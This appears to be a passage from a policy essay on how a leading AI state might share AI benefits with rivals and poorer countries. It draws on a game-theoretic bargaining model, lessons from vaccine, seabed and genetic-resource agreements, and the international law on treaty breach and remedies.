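Stafford and Trager mention remote access to a model as something else a leader could offer a rival, but do not analyse it. It would probably work more like cash than like shared knowledge, because people can use a model every day and learn little about how to build one. A nervous leader would also prefer to give remote access, since it can supervise how the model is used. A rival that accepts access instead of knowledge would make the leader safer and weaken its own position each year.

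### An example with numbers

Stafford and Trager give an example in which the deal works only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. The amounts are in units of the cost of one period's research.

| Assumption | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a period's research produces a discovery | ν | 0.4 |
| Chance that the leader's next discovery is TAI | θ | 0.1 |
| Total benefit of one discovery, per period | α | 0.9 |
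| Expected accident cost to each state when one state does research, per period | λφ | 0.25 |
| Winner's gain from TAI, per period | τ | 1 |
| Loser's loss from TAI, per period | κ | 4 |
| Discount factor | δ | 0.95 |

With a gap of one, the laggard refuses the deal because it has a good enough chance of overtaking the leader. With a gap of two, both states prefer the deal to a race. With a gap of three or more, the leader refuses. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, since both states accept the deal only when the gap is neither too small nor too large.

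Making a discovery that the leader already has would bring the laggard 0.45 (half of 0.9) in every later period, which is worth about 8.6 today. A period's research gives the laggard a 40% chance of that, worth 3.4. This is more than the 1.25 it gives up, 1 for the research and 0.25 for its own accidents. So the laggard gains from doing research even if it has no hope of reaching TAI first, and the leader cannot simply wait for it to give up.

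The leader gains about 8.6 by withholding a discovery it owes. But withholding starts a race, in which the laggard causes accidents and might reach TAI first. Winning TAI rather than losing it is worth 5 more per period, or 95 in present value, so each percentage point of risk that the laggard wins lowers the leader's expected payoff by nearly 1. That risk is enough to deter the leader from withholding when the laggard is close behind. If the laggard is far behind, the leader has little to fear except the accidents, which in this example harm it too little to change its decision.

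This bargain is possible only because the stakes are high. If the loser's loss from TAI were 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would always refuse because it would have less to lose from a race.

### How far the example can be trusted

The values are illustrative rather than estimated. Nobody knows whether the United States is two discoveries ahead of China or ten, or how many months a "discovery" takes. The broader result, that a leader needs some reason to fear the laggard, is much more believable than the exact range of gaps.

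The model also assumes that the laggard's researchers remain just as capable after many periods without doing research. In the example of the US-led project and its partners, the engineers took other jobs or emigrated. If research ability fades in that way, handing over knowledge would preserve much less of the threat. The laggard could keep part of a research programme going in related fields, which Stafford and Trager allow as long as the work does not bring it too close to TAI. Justen similarly suggests that China might at first halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement.

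The laggard's main shortage may be compute rather than knowledge. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, not a research lead of a few months. If that is right, a laggard could receive every American discovery on schedule and still lack the compute to carry out its threat.

For a party worried about breach, the model's most serious limitation is that the game ends when someone builds TAI. The laggard in this deal always comes second and then suffers the loser's loss in every period. It accepts the deal because it values the knowledge it gains along the way more than a poor chance of winning. The model therefore gives no reason to believe a promise to share what TAI produces after someone has built it. It also leaves out sabotage and war, which are among the things a leader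 might make a deal with a rival to prevent.

Stafford and Trager did relax one unrealistic assumption, that each side can see what the other is doing. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret. Some deals then fail, but others survive because the laggard has too little to gain from cheating. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one item on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but if the leader goes a long time without a discovery, it may have nothing left that the laggard lacks. The laggard cannot tell this bad luck from cheating, so the deal collapses even though both sides were honest.

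American sceptics worry more about cheating by the other side. NIPP (2026) argues that China has a record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations. A bargain that either side can end at once is less vulnerable to such cheating than one that relies on goodwill. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that stability depends on how much defecting first improves a side's chance of winning. If each side can detect a defection and respond immediately, that advantage may be small.

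The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the model some support. The superpowers' early drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade. By June 1968, the text also promised the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see a Goldilocks effect here because these countries were close enough to a bomb to be worth satisfying, but not so close that they refused to settle.

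The nuclear case is suggestive but fits the model only loosely. Nuclear weapons already existed, whereas TAI in the model does not. The historian Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, denies that the United States had committed itself to helping states that gave up the bomb. There is also some evidence that states that received civilian nuclear help became more likely to seek weapons, and a leader might reasonably fear the same with AI.

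### Paying for threats

A common objection is that paying dangerous states encourages other states to become dangerous. Justen lists the risk that a government expecting a reward for slowing down may speed up first to improve its bargaining position. If a credible-looking AI programme costs $10 billion a year for three years and earns its owner $50 billion a year afterwards, many governments will want one. In the Goldilocks example, a laggard gets a deal if it is two discoveries behind but not if it is three behind, so a government that expected to bargain on those terms would also have a reason to catch up first.

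Sharing could also make the race more dangerous. Dennis and colleagues warn that giving a laggard specific AI technologies could narrow the gap and encourage it to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. A weak laggard holds off on using the risky technology until it has caught up with the leader, but a capable and very hostile one may use it sooner. This is a good reason to hold the gap constant, as Stafford and Trager's deal does, instead of sharing as much as possible.

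A leader could avoid rewarding threats by paying everyone according to a fixed rule and cutting off anyone who races, which is roughly what MacAskill proposes. But payments set without regard to threats may be too small to satisfy the states that can make them. If his proposed project distributed $1 trillion in profit, China's share of the reserved equity would earn it about $9 billion, less than a fifth of the annual payment in the cash example. China could get more equity as a member, but it would have to buy it.

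Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, suggest avoiding payments by giving both rivals the same AI. They argue that AI differs from nuclear weapons because a state that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on hospitals, while one that forgoes advanced AI also forgoes the medicines and wealth it could produce. But software costs almost nothing to copy, so the leading country could let its rival catch up instantly.

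A promise to share models would not be credible alone, because each side could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the US and Chinese governments to merge leading laboratories, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one that is better than any other. Both governments would put their AI investment into this laboratory, which would train a common base model and adapt a version for each country. Each country would get roughly half of the computing power used to run AI.

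This deals better with the rivalry than an annual payment would, since neither side has to trust the other to keep sending money after it has won. But it would require a lot from the United States. If Parrack's ratio of nine to one applied to the computing power for running models, the United States would have to hand over four-ninths of its total for an equal split. The laboratory might also remove China's reason to race, but it offers nothing to the other 190 or so countries, some of which might decide that they need a frontier programme to be included.

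Goldstein and Salib's more recent *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) relies more on pressure. It came after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown in frontier development. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

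Their claim about China conflicts with Stafford and Trager's bargain, in which the laggard permanently accepts second place in return for knowledge. The disagreement is partly about what second place would mean. A state will accept it if the knowledge is valuable and its chance of winning is poor. But it may refuse if it believes that losing would let the other side decide whether it survives, because older discoveries would be poor compensation for that risk.

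Threats at least avoid rewarding a state for building up a programme to gain leverage, since it may be throttled instead of paid. It is unclear whether the threat would work. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter American controls strengthen China's AI drive, because firms short of resources have more reason to follow the government's priorities. If so, throttling may slow China for a while but make it more determined to have its own supply.

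Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, opposes a package deal and wants AI safety talks kept separate from the economic contest. She reports a warning from an account linked to Chinese state television that such talks could become another attempt to contain China. Modest exchanges of information about risk can be kept separate, but an agreement under which a state would stop its most advanced work probably can't, because the state will want to know what it gets in return.

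### Pressure on the recipients

A provider can also use sharing to coerce recipients, and the threat of cutting off access may be enough. Dennis and colleagues give two examples of conditions that would make a recipient more dependent: a ban on developing competing models, and a requirement to use only the provider's cloud.

Friendly countries have some reason to worry too. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to it and the model went offline. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, links the order to concern that users could bypass the model's safeguards, so it was not an attempt to extract a concession. But Canadians lost access even though they had done nothing to provoke the order.

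A rival has some protection against coercion because it can threaten to resume racing over unfair conditions as well as missed payments. Poorer countries usually have to rely on having more than one possible supplier. Tech Policy Press describes the pressure on them to choose between American and Chinese technology. A country that refuses to commit to one may get worse terms from both, but neither will be able to bully it as easily.

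### Who would enforce a right to benefits?

A government may sincerely believe that everyone is entitled to a share of AI's benefits and still find reasons to delay sharing them. In 2023, for example, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income, as Dennis and colleagues note. The countries that went without this aid could do little about it.

Self-interest can lead states to support a general right to share in AI's benefits if they agree to it early enough. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies companies that promise to share their winnings before anyone knows who will win. When there is no clear leader, such a promise can make development safer and improve every company's expected payoff. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model and reaches a similar conclusion, that some level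 of sharing would stop the race from being winner-takes-all.

Both arguments have limits. Once a company or state knows that it has won, it no longer needs insurance against losing, so something else must make it pay. And sharing makes racers less desperate to win only if they receive a share themselves, so a payment to Malawi does not calm China.

Stafford and Trager's model also predicts little sharing with countries that are far behind. If basic AI discoveries bring small benefits, a distant laggard gives up research on its own, so the leader has no reason to share with it. If accidents would be very damaging, however, the leader may share even with a laggard that could never win, to stop it from experimenting. This helps only countries that are able to do risky research.

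Poor countries may do better to have their claims written into the same clause as those of stronger countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology was a response to countries without nuclear weapons, and the superpowers especially wanted to win over those that could have built them. But its wording covers every party, including countries that could never have built a reactor or a bomb. An AI agreement could likewise give a rival and a poor country the same right to the same service, so that the leading country could not openly abolish the right without provoking the rival. The leading country could still secretly give the rival better service, and the poor country would have to detect the difference.

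## What earlier benefit-sharing agreements delivered

States have promised several times to share valuable goods with most of the world, through agreements on pandemic vaccines, seabed minerals and genetic resources. Nuclear supply deals were usually between two governments. In each case, a few companies or countries controlled what was to be shared, as a few would control advanced AI.

Earlier benefit-sharing agreements have raised very different amounts of money. Drug and vaccine makers have paid the World Health Organization (WHO) $350 million under a scheme for influenza. A treaty on seabed minerals that took effect in 1994 has produced no mining revenue. A fund for genetic resources has received $7,085, though its designers spoke of a billion dollars a year.

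### Influenza: contracts signed before the pandemic

When bird flu spread in the 2000s, affected countries sent virus samples to WHO's laboratory network, and companies used them to develop vaccines that those countries could not expect to get. Indonesia stopped sending samples in 2007. In 2011, WHO's members unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share viruses and receive benefits in return.

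Some of the benefit is cash. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* describes an annual contribution from companies that make influenza vaccines, drugs and tests and use the laboratory network. According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, the $350 million collected so far has supported 86 countries. That averages about $23 million a year, or roughly $270,000 per country per year if divided equally, which can pay for laboratory training but not for a vaccine factory.

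The rest of the benefit comes through contracts. A company that receives the viruses agrees to give WHO a fixed percentage of the vaccines or antiviral drugs it makes in the next pandemic. WHO's *Influenza* explains that WHO gets its share as the company produces it. WHO therefore doesn't have to wait until richer customers' orders are filled, but it gets little if production goes badly.

WHO has signed more than 100 such contracts. AMSA International's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026) counts 19 with manufacturers of pandemic products, eight of them signed in 2025. Most of the others are presumably with laboratories and research institutes. The manufacturers' contracts cover about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, or over 900 million doses, enough to give one dose to about one in nine people in the world.

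These contracts are much firmer than the framework behind them. *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, 2022) reproduces the framework's text, in which member states only "should urge" manufacturers to set aside some vaccine for developing countries. WHO got binding promises by negotiating with companies one at a time.

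The companies have paid the cash they promised but have not yet had to supply vaccine, because the last influenza pandemic was in 2009, before the framework existed. In the next pandemic, a government could stop a factory on its territory from exporting WHO's share, even if the company had agreed to supply it.

### COVAX: contracts that a government overrode

COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, began in April 2020, before there was a vaccine to share. Under the plan, countries would pool their money and COVAX would order from many manufacturers. Each country would receive doses in proportion to its population until it had enough for 20% of its people.

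COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021, though Seth Berkley, then head of the vaccine alliance Gavi, gave a goal of 2.3 billion (Health Policy Watch, *Battling ‘supply constraints’, COVAX May Only Deliver 20% Of Vaccine Target*, 2021). Manufacturers had committed to supply more than enough doses, but Verdict (2021) reported that only 217 million, 11% of the target, had arrived almost nine months into the year. By then 47% of Europeans were fully vaccinated, compared with 2.7% of Africans. IPS News puts the total for the whole year at about 900 million doses, a third of which came in December.

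India's export halt was probably the largest single cause of COVAX's shortfall. COVAX had expected as many as a billion doses from the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, according to Press Herald's *COVAX facility delivered over 309 million doses in December* (2022). The Indian government restricted exports at the end of March 2021, as infections surged at home. COVAX had delivered only 54 million doses when Devex published *India crisis puts COVAX 150 million doses behind schedule*. The Serum Institute, COVAX's main supplier, resumed shipments in late November after making over a billion doses that year, The Hindu's *SII resumes Covishield exports under COVAX* (2021) reported. Most of those doses had stayed in India.

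COVAX's contract was with an Indian vaccine manufacturer, but the Indian government stopped the exports. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if it were signed by the AI company but not by the company's government. India had a strong reason to stop the exports, since its own people were dying. The temptation to break an agreement is likely to be strongest when the shared good is most valuable.

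Other suppliers fell short too. AstraZeneca had delivered 64 million of the 170 million doses in a separate contract when Verdict reported on it. Gavi's *COVAX key strategic issues* (2021) blamed export bans, technical delays and manufacturers that put other customers first. COVAX had also struggled to raise money in 2020, so national governments placed their orders sooner. An investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, summarised in Dental Tribune's *COVAX fails to deliver*, concluded that COVAX had never secured control over its supplies. It was entitled to a number of doses, apparently with no guaranteed place in the delivery order.

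### The Pandemic Agreement: a larger share, not yet in force

WHO's members tried to do better in the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty they adopted in May 2025, according to WHO. Participating manufacturers would sign contracts giving WHO access to about 20% of their production during a pandemic, nearly double the share in the influenza contracts. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. The contracts would cover diseases other than influenza.

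This share is not yet binding, however. The members left the details to an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, and countries can't sign the treaty until the annex is adopted. The members planned to finish it by May 2026, but in November 2026 they were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, reports that the September talks were friendly but still covered basic matters such as the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases would take part.

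Love (2026) criticizes the planned exchange in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, arguing that refusing a company access to samples gives countries little leverage because the company can often get the same pathogen elsewhere. He would instead enforce benefit sharing when a company asks a government for permission to sell its product, since every manufacturer needs buyers.

A similar problem could arise with AI. Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* predicts that many countries behind the frontier will join an international regime only if they share in the benefits. The leading countries may go ahead without a small country that refuses to join, but a large market such as India, or a group of smaller ones, could deny them access to its customers unless they keep the agreement.

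### The seabed: an early promise that shrank

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention declared the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction the "common heritage of mankind". No state could own its minerals, and the International Seabed Authority would license mining and share the revenue equitably, with particular regard to developing countries. The convention contains no fixed formula for dividing the revenue.

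The original text also provided for technology transfer. If the Authority's own mining company could not buy suitable equipment on the open market, licensed miners had to supply theirs on fair commercial terms. The United States and other industrial countries objected to this requirement, among others, and most of them stayed out. To bring them in, negotiators dropped the requirement in a 1994 agreement. The Authority's company and developing countries would have to buy technology on the open market or get it through joint ventures. Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States never ratified the convention.

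In the models described in the previous section, states or companies agree more readily to share if they don't yet know who will win. The seabed agreement shows a limit to this. Nobody was mining in 1982, so no country had mining profits to give up, but the countries with the technology already had a fair idea that they would be the winners. They stayed out until the others accepted weaker terms.

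No company has yet mined the international seabed commercially, so the Authority has had no royalties to distribute. It hasn't finished its mining rules, and its council delayed them again in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

One benefit, a share of the mining sites, did not depend on profits. A company from a richer country that wants to explore for nodules, the metal-rich lumps on the ocean floor, normally has to survey an area large enough for two mines. The Authority then keeps half of it for its own company or for developing countries. A foreign firm can still gain much of the benefit. The Metals Company, which is Canadian, got access to some of these reserved sites through a subsidiary that the small Pacific state of Nauru sponsors.

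The company is now also seeking American permission. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for mining in international waters under a 1980 US law. In September 2026, two conservation groups sued over the first exploration application that officials certified since Trump took office, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The Metals Company expects a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

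A company mining under a US licence would not expect to pay the Authority anything. The United States never joined the convention, so it would not be breaking a treaty promise, though other states may argue that the common-heritage rule binds it anyway. Developing countries would lose much the same amount whether or not a promise was broken. An AI agreement without the leading AI state could fail in a similar way, because most of the revenue its members had agreed to share would go to a non-member.

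### Genetic resources: a price that nobody has to pay

The 2010 Nagoya Protocol covers plants, animals and microbes that companies use to develop products. A company that wants a sample asks the country of origin for permission and agrees on terms, such as a share of any royalties. Each country receives whatever it negotiates. Companies usually keep these contracts confidential, so there is no reliable total of what they have paid.

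A country has some bargaining power under this system because it can refuse to hand over the sample. It loses most of that power once the organism's genetic sequence is in a public database, where companies can download it without asking. The Cali Fund, which began operating in February 2025, was set up to recover some of the lost benefits. It asks companies that profit from such data to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue.

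By October 2026, three companies had paid into the UN biodiversity fund, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Prozomix gave $5,000, E-BIOM $1,085 and TierraViva AI $1,000. Two others had pledged a further $3,571. The fund's designers had hoped for a billion dollars a year, which would have come to almost $1.7 billion by then. The fund had received about $4 for every $1 million of that. At the suggested rate, a drug company with $50 billion in revenue would owe $50 million a year, about 7,000 times the fund's total receipts.

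The payments are voluntary. Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet told the news agency AFP that no country had passed or was even discussing a law to encourage them. A company that pays therefore has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Companies also worry about how recipients will use the money and whether a national government will charge them again for the same data. The pharmaceutical industry's international federation says that the fund overlaps with existing law and rests on mistaken ideas about how companies discover medicines. Sherrington and Healy (2026), in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules*, found documents in which the federation had called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale.

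Governments have meanwhile drafted a detailed rule for dividing the money. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, a draft decision for the UN biodiversity summit in October 2026, would give half to Indigenous peoples and local communities. Of the other half, 20% would be split equally among eligible countries, 10% allocated by income per person, and 70% by an index of biodiversity. The fund's managers could pay out under this interim rule only if the fund reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had. The Grantham Research Institute's *From global biodiversity commitments to local action* warns that the fund's criteria conflict, so technical choices could greatly change who benefits.

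It may be too early to call the Cali Fund a failure. Juliette Landry of the think tank IDDRI says the small total is not enough to judge it by, and that much depends on whether governments create the right conditions. Governments have also fallen short. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that rich countries missed their target of giving at least $20 billion a year for nature by 2025. Still, the Cali Fund's shortfall is a bad sign for voluntary sharing by AI companies. The Windfall Clause would at least ask them to commit before they had the profits, whereas the Cali Fund asks companies that can already calculate how much they would pay.

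### Why some promises did better

| Agreement | Rule for dividing | Promised or hoped for | Delivered so far | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Influenza framework:** cash | Health risk and need | Yearly payments from manufacturers | $350 million | The manufacturers |
| **Influenza framework:** vaccine | Health risk and need | About 11% of production in the next pandemic | No pandemic yet | Manufacturers, or governments that ban exports |
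| **COVAX** | Population, until each country could cover 20% of its people | 2 billion doses in 2021 | About 900 million in 2021 | Manufacturers, or governments that ban exports |
| **Pandemic Agreement** | Health risk and need | About 20% of production | Nothing; the annex is unfinished | Governments that do not join, manufacturers that do not sign |
| **Seabed minerals** | "Equitable", with no fixed formula | A share of mining revenue | No mining revenue | States that license mining outside the system |
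| **Nagoya Protocol** | Whatever each contract provides | Royalties and other benefits | No reliable total | The company using the resource |
| **Cali Fund** | Half to Indigenous peoples and local communities; draft formula for the rest | $1 billion a year | $7,085 | Any company that chooses not to pay |

Under the influenza cash scheme, WHO knows which manufacturers use its laboratories and can ask each of them for money every year. The Cali Fund sets a price, but no particular company has to pay it. The size of the sums may matter as much as the design, though. An industry can easily afford $23 million a year, but it might have resisted a request for a billion, just as drug companies have resisted the Cali Fund.

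When contracts are signed also affects what they deliver. WHO signed its influenza contracts while nobody was competing for the vaccine, whereas COVAX began buying during the emergency with less money than its rivals. Buyers who sign early should get vaccine sooner, but only a pandemic will show whether companies honour the contracts.

COVAX's experience also suggests that spreading production across countries would reduce the risk from export bans. COVAX expected up to half its target supply from one company in India. Had that half come equally from five countries, one export ban would have threatened only 10% of the target. The protection would be weaker in practice, because a pandemic may lead several governments to ban exports at once.

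### How far vaccines resemble AI

Indian officials had to choose between vaccinating an Indian and vaccinating someone abroad. An AI project can give another country a copy of its model weights and still have the model for its own citizens. This makes AI easier to share than vaccines if the partners have their own chips.

Remote access is more like a vaccine, because every request uses computing power that people in the host country may want. In an emergency, a government might reserve all its data centres for its own use. An AI agreement could follow the influenza contracts by giving partners a percentage of the computing power available at any time, rather than a fixed number of requests. If the project ran short of computing power, the partners would lose access in proportion, but the project could not use the shortage as an excuse to cut them off first.

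Access to AI could nevertheless be cut off much more suddenly than access to vaccines was. India's export halt stopped new shipments but did not affect people who were already vaccinated. Partners that rely on remote access to AI would lose the whole service at once, and they can't stockpile it in advance.

The partners would also find it harder to spread production across countries. Several companies in different countries could make Covid vaccines, and some made the same one under licence. The partners could get the same protection if other countries ran copies of the project's best model, but the project would first have to hand over the weights and give up much of its control.

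India also had less reason to withhold vaccines as production grew, and it resumed exports after eight months. A state that withholds AI to preserve its lead over other countries may want to keep doing so for as long as the lead lasts.

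## What international law offers the injured party

COVAX's contract with an Indian manufacturer was little use once the Indian government stopped the exports. Suppose instead that, in the example of the US-led project, the United States itself signed a treaty promising its partners AI access and a share of the profits. If it then withheld both, the partners would have a legal claim against the government that made the promise. They could stop keeping their own promises, demand reparation, retaliate, sue, or try to seize American assets abroad.

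### Excuses for stopping

The partners have no claim if the United States was entitled to stop. Many treaties let a party leave after giving notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind the decision. If the AI treaty had a similar clause, the United States could share for three more months and then lawfully shut off access, even though its partners had spent three years not building AI.

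The rules are stricter for a treaty without an exit clause. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can leave such a treaty only if all the others agree, if the parties originally meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A party relying on an intended or implied right must give at least a year's notice. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding.

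The United States could also argue that advances in AI had fundamentally changed the circumstances since it signed. The convention accepts such a change as a reason to leave only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state that signed a treaty about advanced AI would struggle to show that it had not foreseen more powerful AI.

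Safety might be a better excuse for breaking the agreement. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote the standard rules on what happens when a state breaks an obligation, which appear in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). They excuse a state that acts out of necessity, but only if breaking its promise is the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously harm an essential interest of the states relying on the promise. A week's pause to fix a dangerous flaw might pass this test, but cutting off the partners' hospitals indefinitely probably would not.

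Even a valid plea of necessity excuses a breach only while the danger lasts, and the United States might still have to pay for the losses. The treaty could exclude the plea, but a leading state is unlikely to give up its right to turn off a dangerous model.

Finally, the United States could deny responsibility if an American company cut off the partners against the government's wishes. States are responsible for what their officials do and for company actions that they direct or later adopt as their own, but not usually for private business decisions. The treaty should therefore oblige the United States to ensure that its partners have access, whoever owns the machines.

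### Releasing the partners from their own promises

The partners' most direct response to a breach is to stop keeping their own promise not to try to build a rival AI. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention* allows this after a material breach, defined as rejecting the treaty without legal justification or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Shutting off all access to the AI clearly qualifies. Giving the partners an older model might not, unless the treaty describes the model's maximum age as an essential term.

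What a partner may do then depends on how many states signed.

| Who acts | What it may suspend or end | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The other party to a two-party treaty | All or part of the treaty | A sole partner restarts its AI programme but keeps reporting AI accidents |
| All the other parties to a larger treaty, unanimously | The treaty with the violator, or among everyone | The partners end the treaty for all |
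| One party that the breach especially affects | All or part of the treaty, by suspension only, between itself and the violator | A partner stops sending inspection data to the United States |
| Any party, if the breach radically changes every party's position | All or part of its own participation, by suspension only | A partner restarts its AI programme without asking the others |

In a larger treaty, each partner makes its promise to the other partners as well as the United States. If the United States cuts off only France, France may suspend its promise towards the United States, but Japan and Germany can still hold France to it. They may want to, since they are still receiving benefits and a French programme could endanger them too. To suspend its promise towards them as well, France would have to argue that the breach radically changes everyone's position, because any of them could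 be next. The treaty could avoid this argument by stating that a failure to deliver to one partner releases them all, since Article 60 leaves a treaty's own rules on breach in place.

The procedure for suspending or ending the treaty is slow. A partner must normally give three months' notice first. If the United States objects, the states must look for a peaceful solution, and either side can start a formal conciliation only after another 12 months. Reaching that stage could therefore take 15 months, several times the usual lag between the best closed and open models. The convention does allow faster action in cases of special urgency, and a partner that stops performing without notice can still give its reasons when another state complains. But a partner that knows about a breach and carries on as normal may lose the right to invoke it. This could hurt a partner that stays quiet because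 it depends on the project's AI.

The United States and Russia used self-help of this kind under New START, a treaty that limited their nuclear weapons and let each inspect the other's. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas that June. Both said they would still respect the limits on warheads. Each still had a large arsenal, so neither was defenceless when the other stopped cooperating. In an AI agreement, a partner that had given up its own programme would regain the right to build AI, but it would already have lost its engineers and years of development.

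### Demanding repair

Ending a treaty does not cancel claims that have already arisen from a breach. Under the commission's articles, the United States would have to stop the violation, promise not to repeat it if circumstances require, and make full reparation. It could not use its domestic law as an excuse.

Reparation begins with restitution, which means restoring the situation that existed before the breach. The United States would restore the partners' access and return their data centre if it had seized it. If restitution is impossible or wildly disproportionate, the United States would owe compensation for any loss that can be measured in money, including provable lost profits, with interest where necessary. For harm that money cannot repair, it would owe an acknowledgement of the breach or an apology.

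Suppose the project owed a partner $5 billion a year and stopped paying for two years. The partner could claim $10 billion plus interest, and perhaps the cost of replacing the AI its hospitals used. But restitution would only return the partner to its position before the breach, when it had already gone three years without building AI. It would regain access but not the programme it gave up, and a court would find it very hard to put a monetary value on the bargaining power that programme once gave it.

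A state counts as injured if the violator owed the duty to it individually, or owed the duty to a group it belongs to and the breach especially affects that state or radically changes the position of all the others. If the duty protects a collective interest, other members of the group may also demand that the violator stop and repair the damage. For example, if the United States cut off Malawi's access, India could demand that the United States restore it, provided the treaty made universal access a common interest rather than a set of separate promises.

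Malawi might have a claim even if it had never joined the treaty. Under the *Vienna Convention*, the parties to a treaty can grant rights to outside states, and they cannot later revoke a right without the outside state's consent if they intended that consent to be required. MacAskill's draft treaty promises benefits to countries outside the project. Adding a sentence that makes those benefits irrevocable would be easy and would strengthen these countries' legal position, but it would not give them a way to collect the benefits.

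### Retaliating without a court

An injured partner can take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that international law permits to make the wrongdoer comply. For example, it could stop honouring a tax or aviation agreement with the United States. It must first demand compliance, announce its decision and offer to negotiate, unless it needs to act urgently to preserve its rights. It cannot use force or violate fundamental human rights. Countermeasures must also be proportionate, be reversible as far as possible, and end when the United States complies.

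An injured party takes a risk when it judges what response is proportionate. Czechoslovakia and Hungary had agreed to build dams together on the Danube, but Hungary abandoned its part, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting much of the river. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled in 1997 that the diversion was disproportionate, although the court did not question the right to take countermeasures. A partner that overreacts to a partial loss of AI access could likewise break the law itself.

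A countermeasure need not concern the same subject as the breach. The commission's commentary, *Countermeasures*, gives as one reason that "the injured State may already have performed its side of the bargain". The partners have already shown three years of restraint, which they cannot take back, so they would have to withhold something else.

A partner that makes a component for the project's chips could refuse to sell it. If no agreement obliges the partner to export the component, the refusal is unfriendly but lawful, and the conditions on countermeasures don't apply. But World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid export bans, and WTO members may not be able to justify breaking those rules as a countermeasure. Mexico taxed soft drinks and defended the tax as a way to make the United States comply with a different trade agreement. According to the commentary, a WTO panel rejected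 that defence in 2005, and the Appellate Body upheld the ruling in 2006. The partner might still justify an export ban on security grounds, but it should expect a dispute.

Some lawyers would allow direct action, in which the injured state takes what the violator owes it. Chatham House says this can be lawful if it is otherwise a proper countermeasure, and mentions withholding a payment or disabling a computer system used in an unlawful operation. A partner might then claim a right to steal the model weights. That claim looks weak, because the treaty promised the partner use of the model, not a copy, and the partner could never convincingly give back the knowledge. Stealing the weights is also the sort of act the United States made the bargain to prevent.

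The right to retaliate helps powerful states most. While the commission was drafting its articles, some developing countries objected that countermeasures favoured stronger states over small and weak ones. The commentary acknowledges that inequality between states makes abuse more likely. For instance, the United States could accuse a partner of cheating, cut off its access to AI, and call this a countermeasure. If the accusation were false, the United States would be liable, but the partner would be without AI while the dispute was being decided.

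Stronger states could retaliate on a weaker one's behalf, but the law on this is unsettled. If the United States cut off Malawi's access, India could demand that it be restored, but it is unclear whether India could break one of its own obligations to the United States to apply pressure. The commentary calls such cases "controversial" and the practice "embryonic". A treaty that expressly allowed such retaliation would give Malawi's claim much more force, if India were willing to act.

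### Winning in court

International courts can hear a case only if both states have consented. A state may consent by accepting the International Court of Justice's authority in general, by signing a treaty that sends disputes to it, or by agreeing after a dispute begins. A violator that expects to lose is unlikely to agree at that point, so the partners would need a clause in the original treaty naming a court or arbitrator.

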